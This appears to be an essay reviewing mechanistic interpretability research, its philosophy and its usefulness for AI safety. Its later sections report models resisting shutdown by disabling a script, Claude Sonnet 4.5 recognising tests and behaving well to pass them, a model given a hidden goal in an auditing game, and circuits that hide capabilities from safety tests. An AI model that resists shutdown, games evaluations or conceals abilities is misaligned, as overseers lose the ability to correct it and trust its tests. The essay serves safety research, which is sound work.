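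Many newcomers probably won't learn about this work. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular tutorials often begin their review of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's list of milestones begins in 2020, even though their definition seems to cover the automata. Someone who starts from such a list could easily repeat old mistakes, such as trusting a probe's accuracy without a control task.

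Searching for the label also gives a poor estimate of the field's size. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found only 23 publications from 2024 when they searched the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability". They note that such searches miss papers that don't use the term and much of the research that appeared only on blogs. Their search of the medical database PubMed mostly returned papers about mechanisms in medicine. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues tagged more than 200 papers by the methods used to locate and steer parts of language models. The collections differ in date and scope, but the gap suggests that the number of papers found by label is a poor measure of how much relevant work exists.

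### Hypotheses that become definitions

Surveys also differ in which claims about networks they treat as hypotheses to test. Bereska and Gavves list six hypotheses, including superposition, linear representation and two versions of universality. Separately, they define a feature as a unit of representation that can't be decomposed into simpler independent factors. This definition doesn't require features to be linear, but it assumes that such basic units exist. The splitting of the Einstein latent shows how hard it can be to tell whether researchers have found one.

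They also don't maintain this separation later in their survey. They present linear representation as a hypothesis and discuss the circles of weekdays as evidence against its strict form, but then begin the section on circuits by saying that they have defined features as directions. They also suggest that if the hypothesis holds, a linear probe's failure to find a feature indicates that the feature is absent. Anyone who takes linearity as part of the definition could draw that conclusion without checking whether the model stores the concept in another form.

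Kowalska and Kwaśnicka formally define features as directions in activation space. Under that definition, even the weekday circle could not be a counterexample to the claim that features are directions. The claim would be true by definition and provide no information about networks.

Rai and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that activations encode. Their definition leaves the form of the encoding open but requires that people be able to understand the property. Bereska and Gavves reject that requirement because a network may use properties for which people have no concept.

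Zhang and colleagues make their assumptions mainly through their list of objects to study, which includes the latents of sparse autoencoders alongside neurons and attention heads. They also present superposition as an established explanation of why neurons are hard to interpret. Neurons and heads are parts of the original network, but the latents come from a second network that researchers train, and many of them change when that network is trained with a different random seed.

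Their method, in which researchers locate a component and then steer it, also assumes that finding where a model does something shows where to change it. Editing experiments by Hase and colleagues are evidence against that assumption, at least for factual knowledge.

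## What kind of explanation do philosophers think it gives?

Surveys mostly agree that the field looks for mechanisms, but they rarely explain what a mechanism is. Philosophers of science have a detailed answer, based mainly on biology and neuroscience. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) takes it from Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) and Craver (2007), among others. On this view, a mechanism is a set of parts and activities, organised so that together they produce or maintain some phenomenon. For example, the heart moves blood because its muscles contract and its valves open and close in a particular order. A mechanistic explanation goes beyond describing a regularity, such as the heart beating faster during exercise, by showing how it comes about and so where someone could intervene to change it.

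The account of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small has the elements of a mechanistic explanation. The phenomenon is that the model completes the sentence with "Mary". The parts are 26 attention heads, their activities include attending to a name and copying it, and path patching gave evidence of how they are organised. But the explanation leaves out something essential that the MLP blocks do. Philosophers call an incomplete account like this a mechanism sketch. If an automated search gives only a list of edges, the resulting circuit is even further from a full mechanistic explanation, because it identifies the parts and their connections but not what any part does.

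Mechanisms also contain further mechanisms. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a basic activity or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Similarly, an interpretability researcher can treat "this head attends to Mary" as a basic step in a circuit or explain it by the head's queries and keys. Hu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to treat their choice of parts as a hypothesis. They cite a study of the prefrontal cortex in which information about the task could still be decoded after researchers excluded the neurons that were individually selective for it, so looking only at selective neurons would have missed the information in the others.

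### From separate answers to a mechanism

Much research on explainable AI matches a method to a particular user and question. For example, LIME fits a simple linear model to show which parts of an input mattered for a classification. Another method identifies what change would have got a rejected loan applicant approved. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, call this a divide-and-conquer strategy. They accept that it answers narrow questions well, but argue that combining the answers doesn't give us an understanding of how the system works or what it will do in new situations.

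Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the label shows that it mattered, but not why it outweighed the apple. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to text about it. This finding explains the mistake and predicts that other written labels will cause similar ones.

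Kästner and Crook have no objection to taking a network apart. They recommend it, as long as researchers coordinate their methods and combine the results, as biologists do. Their model case is the work by Olah and colleagues on curve detectors in InceptionV1, which combined several steps:

1. Decomposition: the researchers sorted neurons in the first five layers into families by what they detect, such as lines or curves.
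2. Localisation: they followed the weights backwards from the curve detectors to find which earlier neurons contribute what. Simple edge-like filters combine into short lines, then into longer lines and early curves, and finally into curves.
3. Ruling out a rival: the neurons might have recognised a few particular curved objects. But they also responded to artificial curves, whatever the colour or filling.
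4. Recomposition: they compared the original with the hand-built detector mentioned earlier.

The result reduces more than 50,000 parameters to a few sentences. Kästner and Crook consider the recomposition a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would probably have failed. It is strong evidence about curves, but the explanation covers only part of the early layers of an image classifier, and Kästner and Crook want explanations of a network's entire functional structure. Most later work on language models has explained one behaviour at a time, and sometimes one prompt at a time, so the results are still fairly disconnected even though the methods are mechanistic.

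Kästner and Crook also answer the objection that neuroscientists still can't explain the brain after decades of similar work. Researchers know a network's weights and training data exactly, can intervene on it however they like, and can design future networks to be easier to study. Kästner and Crook think these advantages justify cautious optimism.

### A test on a computer chip

Full access doesn't guarantee that the methods will work. In *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2016), Jonas and Kording applied neuroscientists' methods to a simulated chip that ran early video games. Engineers already knew how the chip worked, so the researchers could check their findings.

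When researchers disabled one transistor at a time in a chip running video games, some of the removals stopped one game but not the others. The transistors perform general operations, such as steps in addition, and none is dedicated to a game. But a researcher who interpreted the result as neuroscientists often interpret brain damage might have concluded that the chip had a "Donkey Kong transistor". Researchers could make the same mistake with an attention head that seems to matter for only one of the tasks in a study.

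The chip experiment shows the value of testing methods on systems whose workings are already known. Interpretability researchers have done this with compiled transformers and with models trained to contain a known circuit, with mixed results. The experiment doesn't refute circuit analysis, because circuit analysis has more precise tools than disabling one part at a time, and because a trained network may contain parts that really are specialised for a task.

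### Does a network contain its own explanation?

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that trained networks, or at least those that do well on new data, have an explanation to find, even though nobody designed their algorithms. Such data contain regularities. For instance, a pendulum's positions over an hour follow from one equation and a starting point. They reason that a network that predicts new cases must have captured some regularities of this kind in its internal structure. They call the ideal account of that structure the network's ur-explanation, and their explanatory view is that researchers should try to extract it.

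This lets them define explanatory faithfulness, which is stricter than matching outputs:

> what the explanation predicts at layer i ≈ the model's activations at layer i, for every layer i

For the network that stores x, y and z and then adds all three, the explanation "it adds x and y first" always predicts the right output but gets the steps wrong. For the input (1, 2, 3), it predicts that the middle layer holds 3 (x + y) and 3 (z), but the layer actually holds 1, 2 and 3.

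The definition is harder to apply when the explanation and the activations use different formats. An explanation might predict "John occurs twice" where the model has a vector of 768 numbers, so someone has to choose how to translate between them. Even in the small network, a linear translation could add the stored 1 and 2, and the layer would then count as "containing" their sum. The definition therefore needs a rule about which translations to allow. Causal abstraction needs one too, because almost any explanation would fit if every translation were allowed.

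Ayonrinde and Jaburi also propose four conditions that an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic interpretability. The table gives an example of what each condition excludes.

| Condition | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | The explanation is about the network itself | Explaining an assistant's answer by its search tool or its written reasoning |
| Ontic | It refers to things that really exist | "The pen fell because the aether pushed it" |
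| Causal-mechanistic | It traces every step from cause to effect | "The rod grew because metals expand when heated" |
| Falsifiable | It makes predictions that could turn out wrong | "Every component depends on the entire input" |

The law that metals expand when heated is true, but a mechanistic explanation would add that the atoms vibrate more and move further apart. The mechanistic condition also excludes explaining a part only by its purpose, such as saying that the heart exists to pump blood. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't regard excluded work as worthless. They also admit that the model-level condition is limiting, because when several models work together or use tools, the behaviour people care about may not be explainable from any one network.

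The ontic condition is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe a feature directly, as they can a weight. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the reality of features with the no-miracles argument, which philosophers use to defend belief in unobservable things like electrons. It says that a badly wrong theory could accurately predict new observations only by a miracle, so a theory that does predict them is probably roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this first to networks, which predict new data so well that their internal representations probably correspond to things in the world. They then apply it to a researcher's explanation of a network, which probably matches the ur-explanation if it correctly predicts the activations at every layer and interventions confirm it.

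The argument works better for networks than for explanations of them. A network has to succeed on a huge range of new data, though it may do so partly with memorised answers and rough rules, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge. An explanation has to pass only the tests that researchers choose, and competing explanations may pass them too. When 85 different circuits reproduce a small network perfectly, the success of any one of them is no miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for more than matching outputs, but they concede that the statistical tests used in practice may be much too weak.

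### One explanation or many?

Every output of a network has at least one complete explanation, the record of every multiplication and addition that produced it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation. It is accurate and causal, but much too long to help anyone understand the network. The main disagreement is about whether one of the shorter explanations is the correct one.

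Williams and colleagues criticise researchers for assuming that a network has "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without deciding which level is the real one, and the best level depends on what they want to know. Williams and colleagues apply this view, called explanatory pluralism, to the way larger sparse autoencoders split one latent, such as the one for San Francisco, into several. This splitting is a failure only if the model has a single correct list of features. Otherwise, one latent might be best for steering a conversation towards the city, and several for studying which aspects of it the model represents separately.

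Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept some of this, even though they argue that the ur-explanation is unique. They write that the best explanation depends on the concepts people start with and what they want to do. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". Methods also add assumptions. Using a TopK sparse autoencoder, for example, means assuming that a feature with a small value is seldom important.

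So the two positions differ less than they seem to. A researcher's purpose can determine which question to ask, but it doesn't change whether, for example, a neuron in the card-shuffling network takes only a few distinct values. The subspaces shared by autoencoders trained with different random seeds are likewise evidence of real structure in the model, but many of the autoencoders' individual directions may not be. The evidence for realism about such structure is therefore better than the evidence for a unique list of features.

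A unique explanation could also be beyond human understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if the network relies on it but people couldn't grasp it even with help. Their principle of explanatory optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts play little or no part in what networks do. They say the field depends on at least a weak version of this principle, but they don't argue that it is true. Kästner and Crook answer a similar worry by saying that scientists regularly invent concepts for unfamiliar things. That is a good reason to keep trying, but it isn't evidence about what networks contain.

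### What makes one explanation better than another?

If several explanations meet the four conditions, researchers need a way to choose between them. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect properties that philosophers regard as signs of a true explanation, and define most of them mathematically. One of these is co-explanation, which measures how well an explanation E connects separate observations:

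> co-explanation = log₂ [P(all observations together | E) / product of P(each observation | E)]

Suppose a model fails on two prompts. In one explanation, the failures are unrelated accidents, each with a probability of 1/2, so both happen with a probability of 1/4. In another, a single faulty head, present with a probability of 1/2, causes both failures, so each still has a probability of 1/2, but both also happen together with a probability of 1/2. Co-explanation is log₂((1/4)/(1/4)) = 0 for the first explanation and log₂((1/2)/(1/4)) = 1 for the second. The second scores higher because it links the failures, although the two explanations predict each failure equally well.

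A good explanation should also be hard to vary. If small changes can make it fit almost any result, the fit is weak evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure this with accuracy minus complexity:

> score = log P(observations | E) − complexity of E

An explanation is hard to vary if every small edit lowers this score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suspect that explanations from sparse autoencoders are often easy to vary. Researchers can enlarge the dictionary or allow more active latents without a clear reason, and some latents hardly affect the model's output, so their values can change freely. Circuits provide better causal explanations, but researchers usually study each behaviour separately and have few general laws about which circuits to expect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare listing a model's features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact.

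They are most positive about compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a proof that the model's accuracy is at least a certain value. A researcher could find the exact accuracy by running the model on every possible input, but this would take far too much computation for most tasks. A correct explanation reduces the number of cases to check. For example, if part of the input provably doesn't affect the answer, the proof needn't separately check inputs that differ only in that part. A good explanation therefore gives a short proof and a guarantee close to the true accuracy. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

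These virtues help only if the correct explanation tends to have them. If a network has memorised some answers and uses rough rules for others, an accurate explanation of it is messy, so simplicity is a doubtful guide. Compact proofs partly avoid this problem because a simple but wrong explanation won't support a strong guarantee.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers can also help clarify the word "feature", which, according to Williams and colleagues, researchers use for two things that philosophers keep apart. One is the vehicle of a representation, which is something inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction. The other is the content, which is what the vehicle stands for, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge.

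The "coffee" latent in Llama 3.1 8B shows how mixing them up can produce a bad argument:

1. Llama has a coffee feature.
2. Turning this feature down changes what Llama writes.
3. Therefore, Llama's concept of coffee affects what it writes.

The second statement is true, but it is about the vehicle, and the conclusion is about content. The experiment showed that the vehicle matters. It did not confirm the label, and the latent's effect on the word "coffin" counts against that label.

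The distinction also clarifies the earlier problem of counting features. The days of the week are seven contents, but they may share a single vehicle, the circle.

Philosophers have long asked what gives a vehicle its content. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. An activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the model uses that information, and if the activation can misrepresent the property. The last condition separates representing a property from merely correlating with it. The latent's activity on "coffin" is a mistake if it represents coffee, but correct if it represents the letters "coff". A high correlation with text about coffee doesn't show which of the two it represents.

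Experiments that plant a concept in a model's activations require similar care. Williams and colleagues cite Lederman and Mahowald, who distinguish noticing that something has changed from knowing what the new content is. They argue that Lindsey's results show only that models can notice a change.

### When is a model deceiving someone?

Many researchers hope to detect when a model is deceiving people by looking at its activations. Williams and colleagues argue that this requires a definition of deception. On the standard philosophical view, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief, and lying means asserting something one doesn't believe. A model that writes fiction, plays a role or makes an honest mistake may produce false statements without deceiving or lying.

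These definitions require intentions and beliefs, and whether language models have them is controversial. A weaker definition could count any output that predictably misleads users as deceptive, but then researchers could detect deception from behaviour and would have no special need to look inside the model. To detect it from activations, they need an internal state that works enough like a belief to compare with what the model says.

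In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and presented this as extracting the model's beliefs. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes generalised poorly, and argued that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it to guide its behaviour. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets and added interventions to test whether the states they found affected the output. This is one of the clearer cases in which a philosophical objection changed the experiments. The new experiments don't settle whether the states are beliefs, which Herrmann and Levinstein now treat as a matter of degree.

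Once researchers find a suspicious circuit, they have to make an ethical judgement about whether to remove it. Williams and colleagues imagine three such circuits. One hides from safety tests that a model can write malware, one withholds public figures' home addresses, and one withholds a diagnosis and sends a user with chest pain to emergency care. All three conceal information, but only the first should clearly be removed. By the standard definition, withholding an address isn't deception unless it is meant to make the user believe something false. A detector for concealed information would therefore flag behaviour that developers want to keep.

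### Beliefs and goals

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes explaining AI systems by their attitudes towards whole propositions, such as beliefs, goals and probabilities. Finding concepts isn't enough to know what a system is trying to do, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether it represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the system's attitude, since believing that a war has begun is very different from wanting one. Chalmers's long-term aim is a thought log, a running list of a system's most important attitudes.

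Current methods provide only parts of this. Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts. Feng and colleagues went further, using probes that pick out names and countries and another that detects which of them belong together. They could then recover facts such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only from a narrow set chosen in advance. Their method also covers only something like belief. To train a similar probe for goals, researchers would need examples of systems whose goals they already knew.

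To the objection that AI systems have no minds and so no beliefs, Chalmers replies that researchers can use a broader notion. Even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target, and nobody needs to decide whether it has a mind to find that useful. A harder problem is that different logs can fit the same behaviour, as in this chess example:

| | One log | A rival log |
|---|---|---|
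| Goal | Win the game | Lose the game |
| Judgement | Moving the queen to f8 will probably win | Moving the queen to f8 will probably lose |
| Action | Move the queen to f8 | Move the queen to f8 |

Chalmers allows evidence from inside the system, which can help here. If the state behind the judgement is usually active before moves that lead to wins, it probably represents winning, and the first log is more plausible. He notes that many philosophers now combine evidence about what a state responds to with evidence about what it causes, because neither seems to be enough by itself. The first kind is weaker for goals, which may concern things that have never happened.

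A log could also leave out differences that matter later. Two networks might both believe that a key is in the chest or the drawer, but one might store a single fixed statement and the other a probability for each place. They could then behave differently after learning that the chest is probably empty. Chalmers suggests adding the mechanism behind each attitude to the log, which would restore some of this detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class propositional interpretability as outside mechanistic interpretability because it doesn't trace causes step by step. Chalmers accepts that an account of the algorithm will often predict a system's behaviour better, but thinks that beliefs and goals can explain the behaviour with reasons that people understand.

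## Should the goal be complete understanding or useful tools?

No method covered so far fully explains a large language model, either by its algorithms or by its beliefs and goals. Researchers disagree about whether a full explanation should remain the goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team was disappointed by its own and others' progress towards that goal, and now picks problems where it can measure success. Gao (2025), an OpenAI researcher, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the field should still aim to understand networks fully.

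### Choosing problems with measurable answers

Pragmatic researchers start from a goal that matters for safety, such as catching a model that secretly works against its users. They then choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that should track progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and build something more elaborate only if those fail.

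Nanda's team worked this way when Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist shutdown. While the model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal, the researchers told it that it would shut down before it had finished. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations. Palisade, another group, later found that some Codex models occasionally resist even with that instruction, so the explanation may not cover every model.

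*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also sets out the team's view that networks have some readable structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. The team thinks past successes came from the readable part and that researchers have made little progress on the rest. It is willing to leave these rules unexplained if it can limit the harm they might do. It also expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models, so it thinks methods tested now will still be useful.

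The team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests before release. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

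The tests are artificial, so the 8% doesn't show how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Subtracting the vector might also have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it, if the vector contained something related to misalignment. Nanda's team raises this possibility but doesn't think it happened. Even so, the experiment gave evaluators a good reason to question the original 0%.

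The pragmatic programme's best example came from Lindsey's team, which doesn't quite follow the programme's method. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research, and prefers to explore a strange behaviour until he understands it.

A second example is the auditing game described by Barez and colleagues. In 2025, Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, then asked teams who didn't know the goal to find it. The teams used different techniques, which the organisers could compare because they knew the right answer. Sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped to find the goal, but the auditors also had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious fine-tuning documents. Nanda's team points out that some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search, which might not work on a model that had developed a hidden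 goal by itself.

### Aiming for a complete account

Gao compares the pragmatic approach to fixing software by changing settings until the fault disappears. The fix may work, but nobody knows when it will stop working. A programmer who steps through the code with a debugger often finds several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects advanced AI to look very different from current models, which makes it more important to know why a safety method works.

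The argument sets a demanding standard for safety evidence. If researchers have explained only part of a model, the rest may contain a dangerous mechanism. To rule that out, they need an account of everything that could affect the behaviour. This assumes that such an account exists in a form people can follow, or that researchers can train networks that have one. Gao accepts that full understanding may turn out to be impossible.

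Gao proposes measuring progress with tests that become stricter over time. One test replaces a model's real activations with those predicted from written explanations of its features, and checks whether the model still performs well. Another applies causal scrubbing to its circuits. Researchers have to begin with weaker tests because every current method scores zero on the strictest ones they can devise. Gao thinks this creates an incentive problem, because a circuit that passes a harder test can look no more impressive in a paper than an earlier circuit that passed an easier one.

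The main evidence for this programme comes from OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers. Training forces most of their weights to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. Gao compares the resulting circuits with GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit, whose 26 heads have 1,664 channels in total. In the sparse models, about six attention channels and neurons were enough to explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The researchers also used a stricter test, setting everything outside the circuit to its average over all the training text, whereas the GPT-2 study used averages over similar sentences.

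The comparison is uneven because the sparse models were newly built to be readable. Sparsity also makes a model less capable, because weights fixed at zero can't help it predict text, and Gao writes that the approach cannot scale to the most advanced models. A realistic next target is an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. Even in the sparse models, neurons picked at random are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. Gao hopes to link sparse models to existing ones on narrow sets of inputs, which would make the results more relevant to models that people use.

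One commenter on Gao's essay argues that complete understanding is unattainable because a model absorbs more detail about the world than any person could hold. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because being certain of an answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model would change it. A less certain answer might be enough, but self-repair and attention heads that suppress the right answer make even that difficult in practice.

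Another commenter defends the ambitious programme by arguing that if developers use a pragmatic tool's warning signal to decide how to change a model, they may end up with a model that no longer triggers the signal but still has the problem. A deeper account could show where the problem comes from, and might be harder to evade. That is a good reason to want a deeper account, but it doesn't show that researchers can produce one in time. Nanda's team agrees that some researchers should keep trying, but claims that more of them should move to pragmatic work.

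### Do activations add anything to a transcript?

Both programmes need to know whether current tools help anyone explain behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this with thousands of oddities in models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain this function:

> randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

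Gemma gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the function actually returns values from 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses because of misleading parameter names. When an AI investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30.

The researchers turned such experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs". They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. Another AI model read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions, it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The table shows the chance that the model rated a random true claim above a random false one; guessing would score 0.5.

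| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved the predictions, and two made Gemini's much worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3 8B, and for different numbers of tool calls. All four researchers had helped develop at least one of these tools, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

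The interpretability tools sometimes improved the predictor's answer, but made it worse about as often. In one case, Gemma called a tool for the streaming site Twitch with the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Because xqc is a famous streamer and the natural language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but among 479 claims where the edit mattered, Karvonen and colleagues found only three for which a description said that one caused the other.

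The test excluded steering and patching, because changing the model's activations would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. It also excluded circuit tracing, which might reveal the missing connections. Anyone who can edit a prompt can answer the test's questions without an interpretability tool. The harder questions are those that no prompt edit can settle, such as whether a model represented its situation as a possible test without saying so. Failure on the easier questions suggests that the tools may also fail on these, but doesn't prove it.

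Auditing games, by contrast, have given more favourable results. *AuditBench* (2026) gives AI auditors activation-oracle or logit-lens readings from 50 prompts to help them find a model's hidden behaviour, and Karvonen and colleagues cite it among several studies in which such tools clearly helped. They think the difference comes from the fine-tuning. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, for instance, the word may show up in its activations although it appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. That clue is missing when an ordinary prompt causes the behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also reports that interpretability results on models with planted quirks depend strongly on how researchers trained the models. A success in one game may therefore not carry over to another, let alone to a model with a naturally occurring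 problem.

Some researchers value these tools mainly as a source of hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues tested this use too, with four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts for every case and model. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Researchers must also still find out which hypothesis is right, and the main experiment suggests the tools don't yet help much with that.

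### Are networks too complex to explain this way?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the ambitious programme rests on a mistake. Networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts that interact weakly and nonlinearly. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect that tracking neurons will work better. A large model's weights can take up terabytes. If a paragraph could explain its behaviour, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A shorter explanation would have to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

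The argument about size counts against a short explanation of a whole model, but single behaviours can still have short explanations. The induction circuit can be described in a few sentences, and understanding it doesn't require a list of every fact stored in the model. The comparison with other sciences also partly supports mechanistic explanation, since biologists explain the heart mechanistically without starting from subatomic particles.

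The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. Nanda's team accepts that the messy rules exist but has no good method for explaining them. Gao's programme would eventually have to explain them, and so far it has clear results only for selected behaviours in small models.

In their article for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott also call the practical returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". They cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers spent months finding the components behind one task, but when the task's format changed slightly, those components explained the model's behavior less well. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite saliency maps, which most surveys don't count as mechanistic interpretability.

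Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists practical benefits in reply. The discovery of induction heads led to better state-space models, an alternative to transformers, and work on the internals of vision transformers led to improvements in those models. These examples are evidence against the claim that the research has had no use, but most are improvements in performance, so they leave open whether it has made models safer.

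Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to change a model's behaviour. In support, they note that removing whole layers often changes a model's behaviour very little. Part of that robustness may come from self-repair, which researchers discovered by studying individual components. Their proposal is also close to the steering that Nanda's team recommends, so the two groups disagree more about whether detailed mechanisms are worth studying at all than about what to do next.

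### Four other programmes

Barez and colleagues describe four more research programmes, which differ in what they study and can overlap with either side of this debate.

| Programme | Subject | What counts as success | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental | How features and circuits form during training | Measurable stages that match the appearance of a mechanism | Needs saved copies of the model from throughout training |
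| Across training time | How data and training choices lead to a behaviour | Predicting or preventing the behaviour early | Needs access to the training process |
| Introspective | A model's explanations of itself | Reports that agree with independent tests | Convincing but false explanations |
| Automated | Features and circuits, studied at scale by AI | Wide coverage that remains accurate | One error can spread to every explanation |

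Developmental researchers mainly want to explain how learning works, while those who study behaviour across training time want to control the result. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, removed material about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such material.

Research that relies on models' introspection would benefit if models had special access to their own states, but the evidence is mixed. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about each model to predict how prompt edits would change its behaviour. The two models predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well, and the same was true of Llama's. An earlier study of the same two models found that they predicted their own behaviour better on a narrower task, and the researchers can't yet explain why the results differ.

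### Does understanding a model make it safer?

Much of the field assumes that understanding how models work internally will help make them safer, but Barez and colleagues call this assumption "largely untested". Some safety measures don't require this understanding. For example, filtering the training data made models safer without anyone having to explain a circuit.

The two DeepMind examples show why the question is hard to answer. With Sonnet 4.5, researchers repaired a safety test by changing the model's activations, but they didn't explain how the model recognises tests. Nanda's team classes this as using a model's internals without interpretability. With Gemini, the researchers did come to understand the behaviour, but by reading and editing text. The first example is evidence that access to internals can help with safety and the second that understanding a behaviour can, but neither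 shows that understanding the internals helps.

A method called PISCES comes closer. It uses sparse-autoencoder latents to find the parts of the MLP weights that write a dangerous concept to the residual stream, then edits those weights. Barez and colleagues report that it reduced accuracy on the targeted concepts almost to chance and damaged other knowledge less than earlier methods did, but they warn that certain prompts may still recover some of the targeted knowledge.

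Understanding can also make a system less safe. Suppose a team has examined 30% of a model's computation and reports that the model has no circuit for deception. A developer might rely on that report and release the model, even though the circuit is in the other 70%. Barez and colleagues therefore want such reports to state what the team examined, for example "no deception circuit was found" among the components with the highest 10% of attribution scores. A published account of how a model refuses dangerous requests may also help attackers write prompts that avoid the refusal mechanism, and models may learn to hide information from the tools developers use to inspect them.

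A direct test would give some safety teams interpretability tools and others only behavioural tests, then compare how many real problems each group finds and how often it approves an unsafe model. Auditing games use part of this design, but researchers plant the problems. Karvonen and colleagues used problems that arose naturally, but many were harmless mistakes, and their predictors didn't have to decide whether a model was safe to release.
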